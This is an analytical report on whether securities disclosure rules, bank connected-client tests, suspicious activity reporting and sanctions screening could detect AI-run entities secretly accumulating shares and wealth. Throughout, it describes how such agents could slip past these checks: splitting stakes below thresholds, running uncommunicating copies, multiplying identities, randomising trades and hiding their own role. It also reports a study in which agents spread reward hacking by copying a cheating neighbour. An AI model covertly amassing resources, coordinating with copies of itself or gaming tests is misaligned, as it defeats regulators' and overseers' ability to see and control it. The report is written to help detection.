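Seven companies that each own about 4.3% of a listed supplier together own 30% of it, which is often enough to decide a shareholder vote. Under the American 5% disclosure threshold, none of them has to announce its stake. Under Britain's 3% threshold, all seven would have to, but readers would see seven apparently unrelated companies with different directors.

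### When the law adds stakes together

When investors act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of a company's shares, American law treats them as one person and adds up their stakes. According to SEC guidance in the Federal Register (2023), Congress included this rule because it expected investors who wanted control to each stay just below the threshold. Investors can count as a group without a written or even an express agreement, but there must be at least some sign of an informal arrangement or of coordination towards a common purpose. Similar actions alone are not conclusive, and coincidental contact is not enough.

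Courts can infer from circumstantial evidence that investors formed a group. The SEC's examples include strategy meetings with lawyers, messages between them, attempts to recruit others, shared dissatisfaction with certain managers and a pattern of coordinated purchases. Most of this evidence comes from people talking to each other. Even with emails and testimony, a group can be hard to prove. In the CSX case, appeal judges sent back the finding that two hedge funds had formed one.

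Britain's Takeover Code uses a similar test for a different purpose. Under the code, people act in concert if they cooperate, through a formal or informal understanding, to obtain or consolidate control of a company. The code defines control as 30% of the votes. If the seven companies were acting in concert, they would normally have to offer to buy out all the other shareholders when their combined stake reached that level. The code also presumes that some people, such as a company and its directors, are acting in concert unless they show otherwise. The European Union's Takeover Directive likewise requires an agreement, which can be tacit, and lets each country choose the percentage that triggers an offer.

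The European rules on stake disclosure are narrower. They add up the votes of investors who have agreed to pursue a lasting common policy towards the company's management. Seven companies that bought shares and never voted might have no such policy.

### Banks count dependence as well as agreement

Banking law can treat separate customers as one even if they have never agreed on anything with each other. A European bank's exposure to one client or one "group of connected clients" generally may not exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money. Clients are connected if their links are so close that trouble at one would probably spread to the others.

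The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1728* (2024) lists the links between clients that banks must look for. Some concern control, such as a majority of the votes or the ability to coordinate the management of several companies. Others are economic, such as when one company has guaranteed more of another's debt than it can afford, or when two companies get most of their funding from the same source and could not replace it quickly. A bank that finds such a link must treat the clients as one risk unless it can show otherwise.

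This test would work better for AI-run entities than a search for an agreement. Seven companies that all depend on one backer are connected even if their directors have never met. The backer doesn't have to be a client of the bank. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on connected clients under Article 4(1)(39) of Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), written for banks and their supervisors, include an example in which three borrowers depend on a company that the bank has never lent to. The bank must still group the three if it knows about the dependence.

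A bank often won't know that its clients are linked. The EBA accepts that banks can rarely automate the search for economic links, that two banks may reach different conclusions about the same companies, and that a bank may miss links that run through firms it does no business with. It expects a more thorough search once a bank's exposure to a single client exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. Suppose a bank with €2 billion of Tier 1 capital lends €80 million to each of seven linked companies. Each loan is 4% of its capital, so none prompts the more thorough search, but the total is €560 million, or 28%, which is over the limit for a group of connected clients. Splitting borrowing among several companies can therefore avoid the 5% trigger, just as splitting a holding can avoid a disclosure threshold.

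The rule also exists to protect banks from losses. If the seven companies pay for their shares out of earnings, there are no loans to add up.

### Funds that move together without agreeing

Activist hedge funds have tested the limits of the American rule for years. Several funds sometimes buy into the same company within a few weeks, a pattern known as a "wolf pack". One fund may have told the others what it was planning, or each may have read the same accounts and concluded that the company was badly run.

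In 2022, the SEC proposed to state explicitly that investors could form a group by acting together, even without an agreement. It also proposed that an investor could form a group by telling others about its coming Schedule 13D. McDermott's *Final SEC Rules Amending Schedule 13G and 13D Beneficial Ownership Reporting* calls both proposals particularly controversial, and the SEC issued guidance instead of adopting them. Under the guidance, such a tip can still suggest that the investors formed a group if it was intended to get others to buy and they did.

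Some investors think even the guidance goes too far. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026) asks the SEC to find a group only where documented evidence shows a "meeting of the minds". The committee, a research organisation whose members come largely from finance, business and law, describes a mutual fund manager and an activist who discuss a company, separately decide that they like it, and both buy. In another example, an index fund and an activist independently vote against the same director. The committee says that funds now avoid such conversations, or only listen, because a regulator might later cite the matching trades or votes as evidence of a group. The index fund would then have to file the longer Schedule 13D, which signals to the market that it may want to influence control.

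In September 2026, the SEC's staff gave passive investors more freedom to talk. But Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Updates Schedule 13G Interpretive Guidance Addressing Routine Shareholder Engagement* describes the new interpretation as consistent with the 2023 guidance on groups, so the committee does not seem to have got the stricter test it wanted.

The committee has a good case for human fund managers, who have to talk to plan together and whose conversations usually leave some record. AI agents would find the committee's test much easier to avoid, because they may be able to coordinate without talking.

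### What each bank could see of Archegos

Archegos, the American investment firm that collapsed in March 2021, hid its size while trading under a single name. It managed the personal fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, so it was exempt from the reports that hedge funds file with regulators. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) describes how the firm checked a daily internal report to keep its holding below 5% of each company's shares, and switched to swaps when it got close. It spread the swaps over about a dozen banks. Each bank could see its own contracts with Archegos but little or nothing of the other banks' contracts.

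The firm's total positions grew from about $10 billion at the end of March 2020 to more than $160 billion a year later. By then, by its own estimates, its shares and swaps were equivalent to over 70% of the shares of GSX Techedu, a Chinese tutoring company, and over 50% of the shares of ViacomCBS, an American broadcaster.

An employee at one bank came close to discovering this. In February 2021 the employee noticed that the disclosed owners of GSX were mainly banks, as one would expect if they had bought the shares to hedge swaps. The employee calculated that Archegos might have almost 20% of the company if it had positions of a similar size at other banks. Archegos's head trader gave the impression that the banks were hedging other investors' swaps, and the employee's bank let the firm buy more. Archegos actually had about 59%. If Archegos had divided that equally among twelve banks, each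 would have seen less than 5%.

Other banks asked Archegos about its total position and relied on the answers. Its chief risk officer repeatedly told them that the firm's largest holding was worth 35% of its capital, including in October 2020, when the actual figure was 80%. One bank had Archegos sign statements that its shares and swaps in a company together came to less than 5% of that company's stock, and some of those statements were false. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

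Much of the missing information was already in European databases. EU law requires firms to report their derivatives trades to trade repositories, companies that store the reports for regulators. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, later reviewed these reports for *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) and found hundreds of Archegos trades with eight European counterparties. Archegos's positions had grown by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021, and five stocks made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. ESMA concluded that there were warning signs two months before the collapse.

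This is encouraging, but ESMA's analysts knew which firm to look for. Their data was also incomplete, because British banks, which had handled most of the reported trades, stopped reporting to the EU system at the end of 2020. In one stock ESMA examined closely, the European reports showed a position of just over 3% of the freely traded shares. The United States did not require reports of such swaps until November 2021. The banks could not have used the European data either, since only supervisors could see the reports on each firm, according to Risk.net's *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*.

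### One code for each company

Each company has a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code unique worldwide. Regulators can use it to find all of a company's reported trades, such as swaps, even if each bank spells the company's name differently. Governments backed the system after the 2008 financial crisis, when they struggled to work out who had dealt with which of Lehman Brothers' many subsidiaries.

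The code would have been useful against Archegos, but the seven companies would each have a different one. An LEI record can include a company's parent, but only if the parent combines the company's accounts with its own. If the owner is a private individual, the record shows this but not the person's name. Seven companies, each owned by its own director, would therefore have complete and accurate records that don't link them to each other.

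Even matching codes are useful only if someone has access to all the data and a reason to combine them. Different authorities hold the share registers, swap reports and loan files, often in different countries and under different secrecy rules. ESMA called for a framework that would let authorities analyse their reports together. Supervisors study derivatives data mainly to find positions that could bankrupt someone, and a 4.3% stake that its owner has paid for in full does not pose that risk.

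### More names than anyone can join

An AI agent can create new names faster than an investigator can connect them. Computer scientists call this the Sybil problem, which John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, described in 2002. He considered a network whose members know each other only through messages. Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one member of such a network can pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions.

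For example, the network could require each identity to solve a difficult puzzle, since an ordinary computer can solve only one at a time. But a member with ten times the computing power could still pass as ten people. If the network tested identities at different times, one computer could solve the puzzles in turn and pass as any number of people. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help, because enough false members can vouch for more false members.

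Finance does have trusted authorities, such as passport offices and company registries. But they count people rather than decision-makers, so an agent that runs all seven companies through real directors would still appear to be seven separate parties.

### Coordination without a message

AI agents could run the seven companies in several ways that produce the same trades. If one agent sends orders to all seven, its logs will contain the plan. An investigator who obtains the logs may have better evidence than human conspirators usually leave.

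Alternatively, the agent could start seven copies of itself and tell each one to buy 4.3% of the supplier and vote for lower prices. The copies would never need to contact each other, so an investigator who searched their messages from the months of buying would find no coordination. The original instruction would still be good evidence of a common purpose.

Entities might also act together without a plan. Suppose seven owners who have never met use the same AI product, and each asks it to secure supplies of a scarce component. The seven agents read the same news and reason in much the same way, so they buy shares in the same supplier and later vote the same way. An agent might predict that other copies of its model own shares and will vote as it does, and rely on their support. The supplier's managers would face something close to a single 30% shareholder, even though no one had agreed to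 act together.

Even much simpler software can reach a common result without communicating. In simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

A legal test that requires agreement would miss the seven separate owners, and would catch the agent with seven copies only if someone found the instruction. A test based on similarity would catch both, but it would also group together thousands of small investors who use the same product. Whether the seven owners should count as one depends partly on the purpose of the test. They have done nothing to deserve punishment, but the other shareholders might still want to know that one model was guiding 30% of the votes.

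Agents can also become more alike by watching each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that their instructions forbade. Vaid put the agents in networks of 256, let each one see the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

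These agents had not agreed to cheat, but they influenced one another. If investment ideas spread similarly, agents with unconnected owners could buy the same shares after seeing others do so. This is a conjecture, because Vaid tested only programming tasks. Whether cheating spread also depended on the problem and the model. None of the agents in the networks cheated on a second problem, and in a separate experiment Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, even after seeing a teammate cheat successfully.

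### Which links are worth following

Investigators could look for links between entities in at least five places.

| Shared feature | Who could see it | Strangers it might join | How a hidden group could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, whoever sets the agents' instructions | The AI supplier | Clients of one investment manager | Separate accounts, or a downloaded model on its own machines |
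| Funding | Banks, lenders | Companies with the same lender or main customer | Several backers, or earned income |
| Model | The AI supplier, sometimes the agents' counterparties | Everyone who uses a popular product | A different model for each entity |
| Infrastructure, such as servers and internet addresses | Cloud providers, banks, brokers | Customers of one cloud provider | Several providers |
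| Behaviour, such as the timing of trades and votes | Brokers, exchanges, regulators | Investors who react to the same news | Random delays and varied order sizes |

A common operator is the best evidence of common control, because whoever sets the instructions can change what all the entities do. Shared funding is also strong evidence, because a backer can usually make demands. Banks already have some experience looking for it. A shared AI model is very weak evidence when one product may have millions of users. Similarly, the banking rule does not treat clients as connected merely because they depend on the same region or industry.

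Shared infrastructure is stronger evidence of a common operator when it is more specific. Two companies that control their bank accounts from the same virtual machine probably have the same operator, but renting from the same large cloud provider is almost no evidence of a link. Behaviour is the easiest evidence to search because exchanges and regulators already have the trading records, but it is also the easiest for an agent to disguise.

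### 50,000 false links

A search for links among many entities will produce many false links even if the test is very accurate. With 10,000 entities, there are about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2), so a test that wrongly links only 0.1% of unrelated pairs produces about 50,000 false links.

Suppose the 10,000 entities include ten hidden groups of ten. Each group contains 45 pairs, so there are 450 real links. Even if the test found them all, more than 99% of the links it reported would be false.

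The errors become worse when an investigator uses the links to build groups. With 50,000 false links, each entity has about ten on average. If the errors were random, following the links from one entity to the next would put practically all 10,000 entities in one false group. At a tenth of that error rate, each entity would still have one false link on average, which is about the level where large false groups begin to form.

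Blockchain analysts have long faced this problem when grouping Bitcoin addresses by owner. Spending coins from several addresses in one transaction requires a signature with each address's private key, so analysts usually assume that the addresses belong to the same person. If address A appears with B in one transaction and B appears with C in another, all three go into one cluster. This works well because access to the keys is close to control of the coins. But some wallets let strangers combine their payments to protect their privacy. An analyst who mistakes such a payment for an ordinary one will merge the strangers and all the addresses already linked to them. An agent can also avoid being grouped this way by never spending from two of its addresses together.

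A regulator could reduce the errors by comparing fewer entities. It could start with one supplier and compare only the 200 entities that had recently bought its shares, rather than all 10,000. Those 200 make 19,900 pairs, so the same test would produce about 20 false links, few enough for staff to check by hand.

Requiring two kinds of evidence would help even more. If two tests each have an error rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same pair only once in a million. Checking all 10,000 entities would then produce about 50 false links instead of 50,000. But model, infrastructure and behaviour are not independent, because customers of one AI product may share all three. Funding and behaviour would be a better combination, since two strangers who use the same product are unlikely to share a backer.

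The regulator would still have to decide what to do with a suspicious pair. As in the banking rule, it could require the holders to show that they are separate, for instance by explaining where their money came from and who set their agents' instructions. But a mistake is more serious here, because the regulator may wrongly accuse investors of breaking the law, whereas a bank that wrongly groups two clients may lend them less. It would be fairer to treat the links as a reason to ask questions in confidence, and to require evidence of a common plan or controller before adding the stakes together. Seven companies that used different models, traded on different days and bought their shares with their own earnings would give the regulator little reason to question them.

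## Monitoring transactions and filing suspicious activity reports

Stake disclosure covers only shares in listed companies, but an AI-run entity has to pay for almost everything it acquires. The banks that handle its payments must by law look for suspicious ones and report them. In principle, they could notice the entity long before it owned enough of a listed company to have to disclose its stake.

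### From an alert to an investigator

Suppose a small courier firm normally receives about $9,000 a week. One Monday it gets 40 transfers from strangers, worth $36,000 in total, and on Tuesday it sends $35,000 abroad. Banks use two kinds of software to detect activity like this. Rule-based systems flag activity that meets conditions set by staff, such as most of the money an account receives leaving within two days. Behavioural systems learn what is normal for a customer and flag departures from it. Either would probably raise an alert about the courier, but *Project Aurora* (2023), a study by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, cites estimates that 90–95% of alerts are false.

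An analyst compares the payments with the bank's file on the courier and closes the alert if there is an innocent explanation. Otherwise, an investigator at the bank builds a case and may ask the firm for invoices or contact other banks. A case takes about two hours on average and up to 21 hours if complex, according to benchmarks cited in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025).

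An American bank must file a SAR on transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules. It must also file if a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, from when it first detects facts that may justify a report, usually after someone has reviewed the alert. The report on the courier could arrive a couple of months after the money has gone.

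The report goes into a database that 464 American agencies can search. Investigators and their software ran 63.9 million searches in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A detective already investigating the courier's owner may find the report by searching for the name, or a local team that reads new reports may pick it out, but it may also be that nobody ever opens it.

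An agency with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they have accounts for a named person or company. In fiscal 2025, agencies asked about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses, an average of about nine each. This is probably the most useful power in the system for investigating an entity with accounts at many banks, but the agency needs a name to start from.

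In Britain, the authorities have a chance to stop the payment. A bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering" (DAML), which protects the bank from prosecution if it goes ahead. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the transaction for another 31 days, and a court can extend this. Decisions took 2.8 days on average in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

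### Millions of reports, few of them pursued

American firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million routine reports of large cash transactions. In Britain, the latest count is 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* attribute about 84% of these to banking, 14,153 to cryptocurrency exchanges and only 176 to trust and company service providers, although those providers are among the firms most likely to deal with a new AI-run entity.

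British firms made about 58,000 DAML requests that year, which led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as freezing an account (The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*). That is roughly one measure for every 28 requests. The sum withheld from suspected criminals, £382.6 million, was a record.

Critics point out that investigators pursue few of the reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 SARs. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. At those rates, 1,000 alerts produce 40 reports and one or two follow-ups. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that investigators took up about 10% of reports in the EU. In Denmark, firms filed over 80,000 reports in 2023, and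 Axelsen and colleagues note that fewer than half received any follow-up.

The share of criminal money recovered is smaller still. Europol puts it below 2%, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy removes less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds and costs businesses more than a hundred times what it recovers.

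Defenders reply that follow-up is a poor measure, because an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank that sent it. Several agencies may also use the same report. The National Crime Agency gives the example of a single SAR from which the tax authority learns about unpaid tax, local police about a theft and a government department about a weakness in a financial product. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and reported in 2020 that 72% had used bank reports in their investigations. In FinCEN's own survey, 90% of the roughly 1,400 users who replied said the data helped them find new leads, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results.

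Figures from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, are more informative. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one bank report about the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. Investigators therefore found reports while looking up a suspect much more often than they started looking because of one. At the agency's recent pace of about 2,700 new investigations a year, roughly 280 would have begun with a SAR.

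The system may also deter crimes, which counts of seizures don't capture. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday examined official evaluations of the system in 2018 and concluded that the available data were not enough to tell whether it works. Their finding weakens both Pol's estimate and officials' success stories. Pol's estimate of the share of criminal money recovered depends on a figure for the total, and Aurora's estimate of the money laundered each year ranges from $2 trillion to $5 trillion.

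The IRS figures matter more for AI-run entities than this dispute does. They suggest that the database is valuable once an investigator has a name but much less so when nobody suspects anything, and an AI-run entity secretly gathering resources would start out unsuspected.

### Why banks report too much

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, explains why banks file so many reports. In its model, a bank can judge how suspicious a transaction is but cannot prove afterwards what it knew at the time. If an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering, the government cannot tell an honest misjudgement from negligence, so it fines the bank. Reporting an innocent customer costs the bank only the paperwork.

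In a simplified model, let c be the cost of filing a report, F the fine, and p the probability that an unreported transaction will later bring that fine. The bank saves money by filing whenever pF > c, or p > c/F. If filing costs $200 and the fine is $200,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a fine. If the fine rises to $20 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000 and the bank reports almost everything.

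Investigators can read only so many reports, so each one gets less attention as banks file more. A bank that reports every transaction gives the government no information, because it no longer singles out the suspicious ones. The bank also has little reason to monitor carefully if it will file anyway. Takáts therefore recommended moderate fines and a fee for each report, which would raise the threshold to (c + fee)/F.

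Actual penalties are large enough to make the model plausible. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all on TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, a record for a broker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Both cases involved wilful violations rather than a single missed alert, but a cautious compliance officer might not rely on that distinction.

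AI could make the problem worse by reducing c, the cost of a report. Axelsen and colleagues built a prototype in which AI agents investigate alerts and draft reports. They tried it on 816,227 transactions from a marketplace for digital collectibles, where their scoring rules had generated more than three million alerts. If such a system cut the cost of a report from $200 to $2, it would lower the bank's threshold as much as a hundredfold increase in the fine would.

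### Ninety hits among 100,000 false alarms

Even a bank that reported only activity it found suspicious would struggle to find something very rare. Suppose a country has 10 million business accounts, and AI-run entities are secretly accumulating wealth through 100 of them. A detector that caught 90% of those 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 90 hits and about 100,000 false alarms. An analyst who opened a flagged account would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one of the 100.

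| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Hits | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Review time at two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% | 200,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 20,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 2,200 hours |

At the lowest error rate, one person could review all the flags in a little over a year and would find an accumulator in about one file in twelve. Wrongly flagging fewer honest firms would greatly improve the figures in the first row, while catching all 100 accumulators instead of 90 would barely change them.

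Handling the workload in the first row is also possible. Nineteen American banks reviewed 16 million alerts in a year, and AI agents could make each review much faster and cheaper. But that helps only if the file contains something that distinguishes the 90 from the 100,000, and an AI analyst would read the same invoices and bank statements as a human.

### Looking across banks

Two projects from the BIS Innovation Hub tested whether a wider view of payments would help. Most laundering goes undetected, so real data with reliable labels is hard to get. Both teams therefore built artificial payment records and planted criminal schemes in them.

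Aurora simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies, with 29 financial institutions in six countries. In some of the planted laundering schemes, money spread through layers of accounts and came together again at the end. In others, launderers split cash into deposits below a reporting threshold. The team compared what software could find using one institution's data, one country's data or all six countries' data.

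Ordinary rules applied to one institution at a time caught at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning models caught more than twice as many. A graph neural network, which learns from the links between accounts as well as the accounts themselves, did best, catching about 80% when it had data on payments across borders. Supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, also produced fewer false alarms than the rules, by about 40% with data from single institutions and about 75% with national data.

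Schemes were easier to detect in the artificial world than in the real one, because every institution recorded its data in the same format with nothing missing, and the criminals did not change their methods. No scheme lasted more than 14 days, so the experiment provides no evidence about schemes that build up over a year. The team also wanted to pool the data in fully encrypted form, but this required too much computing power, so it encrypted only the personal details and blurred the rest.

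Hertha, a joint project with the Bank of England, examined the narrower question of whether risk scores from the operator of a national payment system could help banks. Such an operator sees transfers between all the banks but knows little about the customers. The team simulated 308 million transactions over a year among 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, and planted 2,000 schemes of ten types. About 1% of the accounts were criminal.

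Banks working alone found 44% of the criminal accounts and the payment operator found 39%. When the banks added the operator's scores to their own models, they found 49%. For types of scheme that were not in the training data, the share found rose from 33% to 41%. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall gain material but small, which seems fair. The network view helped most with schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and sometimes doubled accuracy.

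In Hertha, the payment operator's unsupervised model, which looked for unusual activity without learning from past examples, found 6% of the criminal accounts, and 92–95% of its flags were wrong. A supervised model found 39%. This is Hertha's most discouraging result for finding AI-run entities, because nobody has a collection of confirmed cases of such entities secretly gathering resources to train a supervised model on. The supervised model did find 31% of accounts in unfamiliar schemes, but those schemes were still money laundering and shared features with the examples it was trained on. Hertha also left out business accounts.

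Applying these results directly to accumulators looks even less promising given how rare accumulators would be. Hertha's detectors flagged 1% of accounts, about the same number as were criminal, so at best roughly half the flags were right. This means they wrongly flagged about 0.5% of honest accounts. With the same error rates, a search for 100 accumulators among 10 million accounts would find 49 of them and wrongly flag around 50,000 other accounts.

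The National Crime Agency and the financial sector are jointly analysing some real data to search for crime, as in the simulations. According to the agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025/2026*, this "data fusion" work gave law enforcement over 100 pieces of financial intelligence in a year.

### Growth that raises no alert

The courier firm looked suspicious because its money seemed to come from victims and the payments were unusual for the firm. Banks have tuned their monitoring to detect these two features, and the company with the inactive director has neither. Its customers paid for services they received, and it has bought servers and shares at a steadily increasing rate since it opened its account.

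The absence of crime is partly a legal problem. British banks report suspicions of money laundering, which by law must involve criminal property, meaning a benefit from a crime. Purchases made with honest earnings do not qualify, so a British bank that worked out what the agent was doing might have nothing to report unless someone had also broken a law, for example by lying to the bank. American banks must also report unusual transactions that they cannot explain, but an invoice for real servers is a reasonable explanation.

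Monitoring for unusual behaviour misses steady growth because what counts as normal grows too. If the company's spending rises by 10% a month, each month's spending is only about 21% above the average of the previous three, so a rule that flags jumps of 50% never raises an alert. After two years, the company is spending almost ten times as much as at the start.

A behavioural model would do no better, because the agent has run the account from the beginning, so its habits define the normal pattern. The model might even raise an alert if the director returned and began making the payments herself. Comparing the company with similar firms would be more promising, but it would also flag the fastest-growing honest firms.

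### Signals that might remain

Where the profit goes is one possible clue. Owners of successful businesses usually take money out at some point, as salary, dividends or a company car. An account that earns $1 million over two years and pays nothing to any human owner is odd, though many start-ups reinvest everything. The bank would have to monitor the account for longer than Aurora's 14 days, and an agent that knew about the test could evade it by paying the director a modest salary.

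Staffing is another signal. A company with $5 million in sales and one employee would once have stood out, but the signal is probably losing value each year as honest owners hand work to AI agents. Payments at four in the morning and replies to the bank within seconds are probably becoming less useful signals for the same reason, and an agent can avoid both by waiting.

Attempts to hide are more telling because they distinguish covert accumulation from ordinary fast growth. An agent might keep each payment just below the amount at which the bank asks for documents, or move its business to another bank after a routine question. In the United States, arranging transactions to evade the reporting rules is itself grounds for a suspicious activity report, even if the money was obtained legally. But an agent could hide the most important fact, its own role, by never mentioning it, without making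 any unusual payments.

Requiring two signals would reduce the false alarms, as in the search for linked companies. If 90% of accumulators and 1% of honest firms show each of two independent signals, a search for both would find 81 accumulators and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The signals probably aren't independent, because an honest young company run largely by software will often have a tiny payroll and pay no dividends. If a fifth of the honest firms with one signal also had the other, there would be 20,000 false alarms.

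A bank could then question the people behind the remaining accounts. On September 2, 2026, FinCEN and four other American regulators confirmed that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, provided they do not reveal whether a SAR exists. The statement changed no rule, according to Morrison Foerster, but it removes an excuse for not asking. A bank could afford to call a thousand people like the inactive director. It is less clear that the bank could do much if she had no answers, since failing to understand one's own company is not a crime.

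### The 2026 proposals to concentrate on higher risks

American regulators want banks to spend less effort on customers who seem safe. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule announced on April 7, would fundamentally reform the programmes that banks and other financial firms must run. FinCEN says the rule would let firms move attention and resources from lower risks to higher ones, and would stop examiners and auditors from substituting their own judgement for a firm's reasonable choices. The rule would also require federal banking supervisors to consult FinCEN about significant supervisory actions.

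Examiners would assess separately whether a bank has set up a suitable programme and whether it carries the programme out. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* describes the aim as effectiveness rather than mere technical compliance. Three banking regulators proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The Federal Reserve's version would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. The law firm Pillsbury adds that FinCEN wants to remove disincentives to using AI in monitoring. The rules were still proposals in late October, and FinCEN's would take effect 12 months after the agency issued a final version, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity.

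The proposals address the problem Takáts described. If banks no longer expect a fine for an isolated miss, they have less reason to file so many reports, and those they do file should be more informative. That would help investigators catch ordinary financial crime, and the database would contain fewer reports on innocent people.

This would probably make covert accumulation harder to detect. The company with the inactive director would already have a low risk rating, so banks would pay it even less attention. FinCEN has also delayed SAR duties for investment advisers until January 2028, according to a notice in the Federal Register, which leaves another gap open for longer.

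FinCEN could offset this by adding covert AI-run accounts to its list of national priorities, which the proposed rules would require banks to include in their risk assessments. Banks have years of confirmed cases to learn from for the threats now on the list, such as corruption, fraud and drug trafficking. For covert AI-run accounts, FinCEN would have to describe what to look for before anyone had confirmed a case.

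## Following networks that replace their companies: lessons from sanctions evasion

Banks monitoring payments usually look for signs of crime without knowing who the criminal is. Under sanctions, the government names the target, and banks must look for the companies it trades through. Some sanctioned people and organisations have a state's help and form new companies when investigators expose the old ones. Their cases are the best available evidence of how well financial surveillance can follow one controller through many companies.

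### The 50% rules

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, runs the main American sanctions list. Americans must freeze a listed person's property and refuse to do business with them. Under OFAC's 50% rule, the same applies to any company in which listed people together own 50% or more, even if the company itself is not listed. Two listed investors with 25% each are enough, and OFAC does not have to show that they are cooperating. The rule also counts indirect ownership. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both companies are blocked, even though the person's effective stake in B is only 25%.

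Suppose a listed trader called Viktor owns all of a shipping broker. He sells 51% to his former driver, who pays with a loan from Viktor and can repay it only from the broker's profits. Viktor keeps 49% and the right to choose the director. On paper, the rule no longer blocks the broker, because the rule counts ownership, not control. OFAC could treat the sale as a sham or add the broker to the list, but it would first have to learn about the loan. British and EU sanctions also cover companies that a listed person controls with a smaller stake, so a British or EU bank would have to freeze the broker's account if it learned of the arrangement.

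The US Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for export controls in September 2025. American suppliers need a licence to sell many goods to companies on Commerce's lists, and the new rule extended this to companies in which listed firms own at least half. Commerce suspended the rule for a year that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China. During the suspension, suppliers do not automatically need a licence to sell to a listed firm's new subsidiary, even if they would need one to sell to the parent. This also matters for advanced chip smuggling.

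### Iran's shadow banking

Iran needs a way to collect dollars for oil that American sanctions are meant to keep off the market. Iranian exchange houses, which handle foreign currency, use front companies abroad to receive the money and pass it on. FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) describes the usual route. A buyer pays an oil company in the United Arab Emirates or Singapore. That company pays a shell company in Hong Kong, which often banks in mainland China and which then pays another shell in Dubai. Other payments go to shipping firms and to suppliers of restricted technology. The dollars pass through accounts that foreign banks hold at American banks, so compliance staff at the American banks can see transfers between companies that are not the banks' customers.

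FinCEN found about $9 billion of these payments in 2024, in 2,027 transactions. It counted only transfers of $500,000 or more whose link to Iran it could corroborate. 166 companies conducted 95% of the activity, an average of roughly $50 million each.

According to OFAC, the brothers Mansour and Nasser Zarringhalam ran exchange houses in Iran and from there oversaw front companies in Hong Kong and the Emirates, with names like Magical Eagle and Golden Pen General Trading. American investigators could not question the brothers in Iran, but the arrangement depended on trusting many people with large sums. OFAC cites Iranian whistleblowers who described government agents embezzling billions of dollars through the network.

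FinCEN identified likely shell companies partly by their recent formation, minimal internet presence and large payments with no clear purpose. It also looked for companies that had similar names to ones OFAC had already listed, or shared their addresses or business partners. Investigators could therefore use one exposed company to find others, with far fewer false links than if they searched all companies.

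Some of FinCEN's cases suggest how quickly Iran replaces an exposed company, though FinCEN did not measure this. One recently formed Hong Kong shell sent about $80 million to five shells in the Emirates between August and December 2024. Enforcement was slower. In June 2025, OFAC listed dozens of companies from a network that had helped sell billions of dollars' worth of oil since 2022. Another front company moved nearly $300 million in about seven months before OFAC listed it.

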